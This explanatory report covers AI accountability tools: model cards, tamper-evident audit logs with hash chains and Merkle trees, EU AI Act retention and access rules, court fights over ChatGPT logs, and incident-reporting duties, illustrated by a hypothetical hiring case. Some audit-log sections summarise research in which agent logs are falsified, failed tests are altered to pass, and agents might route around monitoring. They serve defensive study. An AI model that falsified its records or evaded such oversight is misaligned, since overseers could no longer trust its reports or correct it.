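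On average, developers of the other 25 models had answered two of the ten questions about training data from the first edition of the index, and nine models scored zero. No developer gave information about data licences. A single researcher did the search without contacting the companies and may have missed some information, but a journalist or an injured person would probably search less thoroughly. The database is also skewed towards incidents that reach the English-language news.

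In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public image collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, included more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. The researchers struggled to find out which other models had used the same collection. Their search would have been much easier if each model's card had named its training data.

### Weak incentives or the wrong format

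Companies may leave these gaps because they gain little from filling them. They publish what helps them sell a model, which is why 12 of the 13 companies in the index reported capability tests but only four reported risk tests at release. Reporting a risk can also help someone who later sues the company. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and Google cited trade secrets when it declined to give Wan and colleagues exact figures on computing power.

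Customers can change these incentives. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

The other explanation is that the format doesn't fit the information or its readers. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Hugging Face's own research found that developers considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model often can't describe the original training data because they never received that information. In the German study, developers of 38 of the 39 models did not list the kinds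 of AI system their model was suited to, which can't be done briefly for a general-purpose model.

Each explanation accounts for different gaps. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model and could easily add that number to the card, so leaving it out is a choice. But even a willing developer may struggle to list the limitations of a model with thousands of possible uses. Stronger incentives also would not make a 28,000-word document readable for someone with a health question.

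Making cards compulsory should also have different results under the two explanations. If incentives are the main problem, developers should quickly fill in the fields that a law with penalties names and change little else. California's frontier law doesn't require the card to describe training data, for example, so that gap should remain there. The EU's compulsory public summary of training data is a better test, and Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in later editions of the index. If the format is the main problem, developers will fill the new fields with stock phrases that leave readers no better informed.

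Early evidence from the EU is inconclusive. Dalerci and colleagues found that models from companies that had signed the code of practice averaged 27.6 points, against 26.3 for the rest. But several of the signatories' models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out before the code existed, and much of what signatories write under it is confidential.

Legislators can expect compulsory model cards to work best when they require specific facts that the developer already has, such as the amount of computation used, the main data sources, and error rates on a named test. For limitations and suitable uses, they would probably also need to change the form of disclosure, for instance by requiring a warning inside the product. An index score would rise even if developers merely filled in the fields, so checking whether the cards had become more useful would require surveying readers again after the rules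 took effect.

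## What an audit log records and how tampering is detected

Unlike a model card, an audit log can show how a system reached a particular decision, but only if it records the right fields. The company has to choose those fields in advance because it can't recover values the software didn't save.

### The record of one decision

The table shows what Tallis's tool and the hospital's software might record about Maria's application. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that Tallis gives the language model before it reads any application.

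| Field | Maria's entry | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 09:12:31 | Did the tool score her before or after the faulty update? |
| Model and version | Harrow 4.2, Tallis ranking software 7.1 | Which model card and test results apply? |
| System prompt and settings | prompt 18, temperature 0.7, cut-off 40 | Did Tallis's instructions or the hospital's cut-off decide the outcome? |
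| Input | application 2291, full text | Did the tool receive the whole application? |
| Retrieved documents | job description for ward nurses, third version | Did the tool compare her with the right job? |
| Tool calls | date calculator: 14-month gap in employment | Did another program supply a wrong fact? |
| Output | score 34, "little recent ward experience" | What did the recruiter see? |
| Human action | recruiter R7 rejected her at 09:15:02 without opening the file | Did a person consider her application? |
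| Linking identifier | case 5507 | Which records belong to this decision? |

Some of these values stay the same for weeks, so the software can log each change of model or prompt once and refer to it by an identifier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a format of this kind, which also records who approved each change and why. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank must establish which version was live, with which prompt and settings, and who approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails.

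Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a failure in an artificial agent log and looked for the safety check involved. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the dedicated field returned only that one.

### The record of an agent's actions

An agent's log has to preserve a sequence of actions. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to invite applicants to interviews, and in run 812 it calls three tools.

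| Step | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812-1 | 10:02:11 | nursing register | licence of applicant 5512 | active | not required |
| 812-2 | 10:02:14 | ward calendar | free times, 9 to 13 March | 11 March, 14:00 | not required |
| 812-3 | 10:06:43 | email | applicant 5512, invitation for 11 March, 14:00 | delivered | manager M2, for this recipient and text, 10:06:40 |
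| *Question that fails without the field* | *Did these actions belong together?* | *Did approval come before sending?* | *Which system did the agent use?* | *Who received the email?* | *Did the agent get a wrong answer or misread a right one?* | *Did a person agree to this email?* |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. They also warn against logging only successful steps. If a policy check blocks an agent's first email and a manager approves a reworded version, a log with only the second email would not show that the first was blocked.

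The approval field needs particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that promises that a person will approve every external email. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval covering that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy. If the log for that hour had been lost, an auditor could not tell whether anyone had approved the email. Even a perfect approval record can't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

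*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format in which software records a refusal before the action would have run. An entry written afterwards could describe a check that never took place.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's chain of thought out of the log. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it may contain private information, and that the provider may forbid customers to log it. Without it, an investigator can see what the agent proposed but has less evidence of why.

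### Why running the model again is not enough

Storing the output is useful even when the log already holds the model version, the prompt and the input, because the same input can lead to different answers. A language model normally generates each piece of text by sampling at random from a set of weighted options, and the temperature setting controls how much the choice varies.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten answers to one clinical question are grouped by meaning into sets of seven, two and one. If those shares were the true probabilities, two runs would agree in meaning 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so a replay would differ in meaning from the original answer 46% of the time.

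Turning off the random choice largely removes this problem, but the system may also have changed. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update a model's parameters and system prompts after release, while the companies using the model change the documents it retrieves. Live data changes too, so if an investigator reruns the interview agent in April, the ward calendar will no longer offer 11 March.

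Replay is still useful for finding patterns. If Harrow has kept the old model, an investigator could score Maria's application 200 times, with and without the 14-month gap, to see whether the gap lowers her score. If it does, that would be good evidence of a fault, but only the stored output shows what the recruiter saw.

For privacy, Sharif's format stores a short fingerprint of each input and output in the audit log instead of the original text. Companies that want the original text must keep it in a separate system. The fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but if the company deletes that copy, nobody can rebuild Maria's result from the fingerprint.

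### Linking entries in a chain

The fingerprint is called a hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and the same data always gives the same value. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. A tiny change to the data gives a completely different SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

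h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data. In a simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits, with the chain starting from zero. Maria's score is the third of five. After she complains, someone lowers it from 34 to 14 to make her rejection look more obvious.

| Entry | Score | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
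|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 34, changed to 14 | 19 | 99 |
| 4 | 90 | 23 | 83 |
| 5 | 46 | 07 | 27 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 3, where 7 × 55 + 14 gives 399, whose last two digits are 99 rather than the stored 19. If the culprit also replaces the stored 19 with 99, the first mismatch moves to entry 4. If the culprit replaces all three later hashes, the auditor finds no mismatch. The only remaining trace is the final hash, now 27 instead of 07, which reveals the tampering only if someone else has a copy of the 07.

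A chain built with SHA-256 follows the same steps as one built with a toy function that has 100 possible values, but tampering is much harder to hide. A company can still delete personal data from a chained log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the chained hashes cover a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase the content and an auditor can still verify the chain.

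### Proving one entry among a million

An auditor needs every entry after Maria's to connect hers with the latest hash in a chain. This is slow for a long log and may expose other applicants' data. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

If the log has four entries, the software hashes each one. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and hashes those two values together to get a single value called the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the hospital supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and checks that the final value equals the root.

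This proof takes two hashes for four entries and three for eight, because each doubling of the log adds one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With these, the hospital can prove that Maria's entry is in the log without showing the auditor any other application.

The method has long been used on a large scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. These logs support a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer version of the log contains the older one unchanged.

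### Why an outsider needs a copy of the hash

Neither structure protects a log from someone who can rewrite all of it, as the example with 27 and 07 shows. Digital signatures help against outsiders, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them, but the company that holds the key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. The company therefore has to give the latest hash, or the latest root, to someone it doesn't control. The recipient can learn practically nothing about the applicants from this short string of characters.

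Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer of protection by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed those changes too. But neither layer exposed a fork, in which a company keeps two versions of its log and shows them to different auditors. Each version is internally consistent, so an auditor has to compare it with a Merkle root that the company published earlier. The researchers detected every fork when they used published roots.

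They published the root of each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, they estimated the cost at $2.30 on a cheaper secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the agent produces one entry per second, someone who takes over the computer can rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of entries without contradicting a published root, though entries written after the takeover can't be trusted. Batches of ten reduce the rewritable period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the secondary network to $22.95.

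A blockchain is useful when two companies in a dispute have never agreed on whom to trust. The hospital could more simply send its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, or use a timestamping service that signs the hash with the date. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such services may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and they didn't test their system against such a service. With a daily hash, someone could still rewrite up to a day's entries, but this matters little for a complaint that arrives months later.

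### What the hashes cannot show

These methods show that nobody altered an entry after the software recorded it, but not that the software recorded every event or that its entries were true.

Zhao proves the point about missing events by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any externally stored copy of the latest hash are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only that log can tell the two histories apart.

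In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the program falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs with unmodified software, Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent records. In all 16 agent-building frameworks they examined, only the program that runs the agent writes its log.

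Reading a record carefully is a less reliable way to detect tampering than checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. The model that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

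### Ways to find missing entries

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to detect some missing entries. In *aiAuthZ*, every entry has a number, and the verifier reports a gap in the numbers separately from a hash that doesn't match. Sharif's format recommends ending each session with a count of its entries, which would reveal whether the last ones were missing. But an event that the software never logs gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Numbers assigned by a separate system can reveal such events. If the hospital's website numbers each application before passing it to Tallis's tool, a missing number in the tool's log shows that an application arrived but wasn't logged.

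A stronger method is for another party to keep its own record of the same events. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The auditor can then investigate the fourth email, which the agent's log alone would not have revealed. The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the same account.

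Dai and colleagues tested independent recording more thoroughly. They placed one recorder between the agent program and the model, and another where the program starts processes and changes files. Software then checked the agent's log against the independent one for missing or invented material. In a test with all the rules fixed beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test on other records, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records.

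The second recorder, on the computer, detected tampering even when the researchers made the agent program give the model false results as well. The program changed a failed software test to a pass before sending the result on, so both the agent's log and the record of the model's traffic showed a pass. The second recorder had saved the test's original failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. These results come from five programs and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

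The model provider's records can also help verify a log. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the independent log byte for byte. If Harrow keeps copies of Tallis's calls, an investigator could check Tallis's log against them, but Harrow would have no record of what the recruiter did with the score.

An auditor can spot-check the log without a permanent second recorder, either by submitting test applications and looking for them in the log, or by asking a sample of real applicants for their confirmation emails and tracing each one to an entry. If the tool randomly fails to log 1 application in 100, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one gap, and 300 have a 95% chance. The chance of finding a gap is much lower if the company leaves out only the cases it wants to hide, particularly if it can recognise the test applications.

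Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future systems could also use protected hardware to prove to outsiders that an approved, unmodified program is handling every tool call. This would make the log harder to bypass, though an agent might still find a route that the hardware doesn't cover.

### What logging costs

Published measurements suggest that the basic protections are cheap, while a full independent record takes more storage.

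The design that uses the fewest computing resources comes from outside AI. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes Merkle trees for small connected devices, which have little memory. Aegis, a program whose results Nian and colleagues report, takes the most time. It checks each tool call against a policy before letting the call run, then writes a signed and chained entry.

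| Design | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: structured log with chain, Merkle trees and signed roots | median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*: Merkle trees on small devices | more than 130,000 entries per second, under 5 MB of memory for 100,000 entries |
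| Nian and colleagues: policy check before each tool call, with a signed entry | median of 8.3 milliseconds per call |
| Dai and colleagues: independent log of model traffic and processes | 1.08 times the size of the agent's own records at minimum, 2.78 times as stored |

Even 8.3 milliseconds is negligible next to the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries would take up about 51 MB. Most of these tests used artificial or short tasks. The figures also leave out the work of connecting a logging system to a hospital's existing software, which could well cost more than the storage.

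### Standards still in draft

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but it doesn't prescribe a file format, a hash chain or an independent recorder. Two technical standards should supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events. The draft European standard EN 18229-1 refers to it and is intended to support compliance with the Act.

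According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. It distinguishes changes inside a system, such as falling performance, from changes outside it, such as a new group of users. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage. By late September the European draft was awaiting approval, according to Zhao, and neither standard was finished.

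Work on agents is at an earlier stage. Several drafts, including Sharif's, are circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for an agent's messages and session details. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) aims to connect a user's original request with every later delegation and action. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so publication there doesn't mean that the organisation has endorsed it.

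Some of the drafts do not require fields an investigator would need. Sharif's format has 12 required fields, including the time, the version of the agent's software, the outcome and the previous hash. The language model's identity is optional, and the format stores a tool's arguments only as a hash. A log could therefore meet the draft's requirements without showing which model scored Maria or who received the interview agent's email. Zhao finds a similar gap in another IETF draft, on agent identity, whose minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

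Buyers can act before the standards arrive. Zhao advises them to ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record of the same events is written by something other than the agent.

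## Who keeps logs, for how long, and who may read them

Even a log that nobody can alter is no help if the company deleted it before the complaint arrived, or if nobody outside the company may read it. The EU's AI Act has rules on how long logs must be kept and who may read them, but only for high-risk systems such as Tallis's hiring tool. The Act doesn't require logs for a hospital chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours.

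### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to record, so Tallis has to decide whether these purposes require recording the full application or only the score.

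The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must at least record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not record inputs that produced no match. This protects people who merely walked past the camera, but it also prevents investigators from using the minimum log to find out how often the system missed someone.

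Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and neither article defines control. If Tallis runs the tool on its own servers and the hospital uses it through a browser, Tallis probably controls the logs and the hospital may have none to keep. If the hospital runs the tool on its own computers, the duty falls mainly on the hospital. The two should settle this in their contract, because otherwise each could assume the other has the logs.

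Six months is only a minimum. Depending on the country, a rejected applicant may have longer than that to bring a claim, and a retention period that ends while she can still sue hardly suits the purpose of a hiring tool. Tallis would be safer keeping its logs until the deadline for claims has passed.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such logging duty. Their five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted originals of published safety documents, so a developer could comply with it without having any record of how people used its model. The developer would still have a practical reason to keep logs, because it must report critical safety incidents and may not notice them otherwise. An outside review published in October 2026 found that one laboratory had left parts of its internal AI activity unmonitored. The laboratory has since widened its coverage.

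### Who can ask to see a log

Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can obtain logs from a provider by making a reasoned request, and must treat what it receives as confidential. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities.

Since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, have had to send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on sale. That authority then asks the provider or deployer for anything it doesn't already have. An equality commission can still approach a company directly if another law gives it the power to do so.

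Maria has fewer rights under the Act. The hospital must tell her that it used a high-risk system in the decision, but none of these articles entitles her to the log. She could ask for a copy of her own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That copy should include her score, but it would not include other applicants' scores, which she would need to show that the tool marked down people who had taken parental leave.

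### One rejection, three sets of records

Suppose the high-risk duties already apply to Maria's application of 4 March, which the tool scored at 34 and a recruiter rejected without opening. Three organisations each hold part of the record.

| Company | What it may hold | What it can't show | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow, the model's developer | the text it received, the model's answer, the model version | what the hospital did with the answer | none under the logging articles |
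| Tallis, which built the tool | the application, its own instructions to the model, the score | whether the recruiter read the file | at least six months |
| The hospital | the score, the recruiter's actions, the rejection | how the tool arrived at 34 | at least six months for the tool's logs, unclear for its other software |

Maria complains to the equality commission in August. The commission asks the market surveillance authority for the logs, and the authority's request reaches Tallis and the hospital on 20 September. The six-month retention period ended on 4 September. If neither company knew about the complaint, and six months was a suitable period, both could lawfully have deleted all the logs.

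Suppose they kept their logs anyway. Tallis's log shows that it sent Maria's full application to the model and got back a 34, and Tallis suspects that Harrow had changed the model without saying so. But Harrow deletes its copies of customers' requests after 30 days. Harrow is not the provider of the hiring tool, so Article 19 doesn't apply to those copies.

The national authority can seek information about Harrow's model through the AI Office. Under Article 75 of the EU AI Act (2024), an authority that can't get the information it needs about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This could produce documents about the model version, but it couldn't recover a request that Harrow deleted in April.

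The July amendment lets the AI Office order companies to retain data, which would help if an order came early enough. But the power covers only systems the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. It would probably apply if Harrow sold a hiring tool of its own, but not to Tallis's tool.

Tallis can do more through its contract. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that Tallis needs to comply, and the European Union has now made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Tallis could ask Harrow for an identifier for each request, notice of every model change, and a longer retention period. A small company may not get all of this from a large supplier, even with legal backing.

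The hospital's recruitment software recorded that nobody opened Maria's file, but the deployer's duty to keep logs doesn't cover that record. The duty applies to logs that the high-risk system itself generates, and the recruitment software is a separate program. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. Maria's case supports this argument, since whether a person considered her application may be the most important fact in the dispute, yet the record of it has the least legal protection. By contrast, the rules for biometric systems require a record of who checked the result.

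Teichmann argues that each company should answer for the part of the system it can influence. This is a sensible way to decide who keeps which file, but it leaves nobody responsible for matching the files afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who reviewed 122 studies, write that organisations using language models routinely lack both a named accountable person and a traceable record of how an output was produced. One inexpensive improvement would be to give Maria's application the same case number in all three companies' systems.

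### Privacy and trade secrets

Every additional copy of Maria's application gives someone another chance to steal or misuse it. The application contains her work history and perhaps details of her health. Tallis's logs also contain its scoring rules, which a competitor would like to see.

Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it. A legal duty to keep a log is itself a reason to hold the data, which reduces the conflict with the six-month minimum. But after six months Tallis has to justify keeping the log longer, and a vague wish to be ready for complaints may not be enough. Teichmann wants AI and data-protection authorities to issue coordinated guidance on personal data in logs. Without it, a cautious company could break the logging rule by deleting data too early or the GDPR by deleting it too late.

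The Act's rules for police suggest one way to reconcile the two aims. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority. If it refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use, according to the European Commission's text. But they must also document every use in the police file, which the authorities can ask to see, so a record of the search can remain after the images are deleted.

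Some business customers avoid the problem by buying services that store no prompts or answers after the model replies. A hospital may have good reasons to want this, since nobody can steal its data from Harrow if Harrow doesn't store it. But an investigator then has no outside copy to compare with Tallis's log.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case in New York has tested this conflict on a large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

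On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, Law360 reported. The duty to save new conversations ended that September.

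The next dispute was about who could read the logs. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 but left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

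Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to privacy once it had removed identifying details and the court had restricted access, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). On 5 January 2026, Stein rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

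The judges thus treated privacy as a reason to control how outsiders read the logs, but not to withhold them. A random sample works well for estimating how often something happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples. The same sample would be nearly useless for a dispute like Maria's. If OpenAI held 10 billion conversations, the sample would have only a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular one.

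A sample also can't replace conversations that are already gone. On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them. They also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had requested and redacted the sample until it was "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown systematic copying.

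These are one side's allegations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anderson Kill had the opposite worry about the redactions and was unsure how thoroughly OpenAI had removed personal details. Both complaints could be justified, since software that deletes harmless place names may still miss a story that identifies its author.

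Access was also expensive. The News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. To inspect OpenAI's training data, their experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and work on laptops OpenAI provided. Large newspapers can pay for this, but a rejected nurse could not, so she would need a much cheaper procedure to exercise a right to see the evidence.

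### Ways to keep evidence and protect people

One option is to pseudonymise the log, which means replacing Maria's name with a code and storing the key elsewhere. This is easy when the name has its own field, but an application is mostly free text, and a colleague might recognise her from her last two jobs. Removing those details could destroy the evidence. If the tool penalised her for a 14-month gap in employment, a log without dates would hide the cause.

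Checking for discrimination may require even more sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. In July the European Union extended to deployers the right to use such data to detect bias, where strictly necessary. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hospital that relied on this rule could not send applicants' ethnicity to Tallis. It would have to compare the scores itself, and many hospitals lack the staff to do that well.

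Another option is to encrypt the full log so that opening an entry takes two keys, the hospital's and an outside auditor's. Staff could not browse old applications out of curiosity, and a thief would need both keys. But the hospital would have to pay the auditor and keep a second, less detailed log for everyday monitoring. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a good reason to open an entry. If Maria had to prove discrimination first, she would need the evidence in the encrypted log to do so. It would be fairer to open her own entry whenever she complains, and to require stronger grounds, such as several similar complaints, before opening other people's.

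Companies can also vary the retention period with the risk. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 applications a month. It would hold 24,000 at any time if it kept them all for 24 months, and 6,000 if it deleted them after six. It could instead delete the application text after six months and keep a short entry with the score, the software versions and the recruiter's actions for 24. In September, Maria's short entry would still show that nobody had opened her file, but not whether the tool had read her whole application.

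A complaint should also suspend deletion at every company involved. The hospital would have to alert Tallis, and Tallis would have to alert Harrow, within 30 days of the decision. Few rejected applicants complain that quickly, so Tallis should keep its own copy of the model's exact answer and Harrow's identifier for the request.

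## Which incidents must be reported, when and to whom

An authority has little reason to ask for a company's logs until it knows that something has gone wrong, and it usually finds out from an incident report. A duty to report has seven parts. It defines which events must be reported (the trigger) and how closely the AI must be connected with the harm (the causal link). It sets a deadline and the moment from which the deadline is counted, such as when the company learns of the event. It also covers the report's content, recipient and confidentiality.

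The table compares five sets of rules: *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems; Commitment 9 of the EU code of practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk; and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| | Article 73 | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | serious incident | serious incident | critical safety incident | same | same |
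| Causal link | direct or indirect, and a reasonable likelihood is enough | same | the event must cause the harm, except in cases of deception | same | same |
| Clock starts | awareness of the incident | awareness of the model's involvement | discovery | determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
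| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | no separate rule | no separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First report | may be incomplete | seven items | four items | four items | three items, though the state's form has a fourth |
| Recipient | national authority | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cal OES | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
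| Open to public-records requests | no | no | no | no | no |

### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
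- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because people often act on an AI system's output. For example, a system that sorts emergency calls might rank a heart attack as minor, causing a dispatcher to send the ambulance late. The system's error led to the harm, even though the dispatcher made the decision.

The item on fundamental rights would probably cover the update to Tallis's hiring tool that gave almost no points to people who had taken parental leave. EU law prohibits sex discrimination at work, and a penalty for parental leave is likely to affect more women than men. The item omits the word "serious", so read literally, it could cover a single unlawful rejection. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the general problem of applying the threshold uniformly, since a company has to report an incident only if it classes the incident as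 serious.

### The clock under Article 73

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. Article 73 also sets deadlines that run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation can't delay the report past them. The deadline is normally 15 days. It is 10 days for a death, which the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of people's rights across several member states.

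The provider's reporting deadline can also run from the date the deployer learns of the incident. Suppose Tallis's parental-leave fault happens in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. The hospital notices it on 1 June but tells Tallis only on 10 June. Under the article, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so on a strict reading Tallis must report by 16 June, not 25 June. The article doesn't define when the deployer's knowledge is "applicable". Article 26 requires the hospital to inform Tallis immediately, but Tallis would be wise to specify a contact and a notification deadline in hours in its contracts.

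Tallis would report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the update affected hospitals in three countries, Tallis would have to report to three authorities. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that develops both the system and its underlying model usually reports instead to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's own country.

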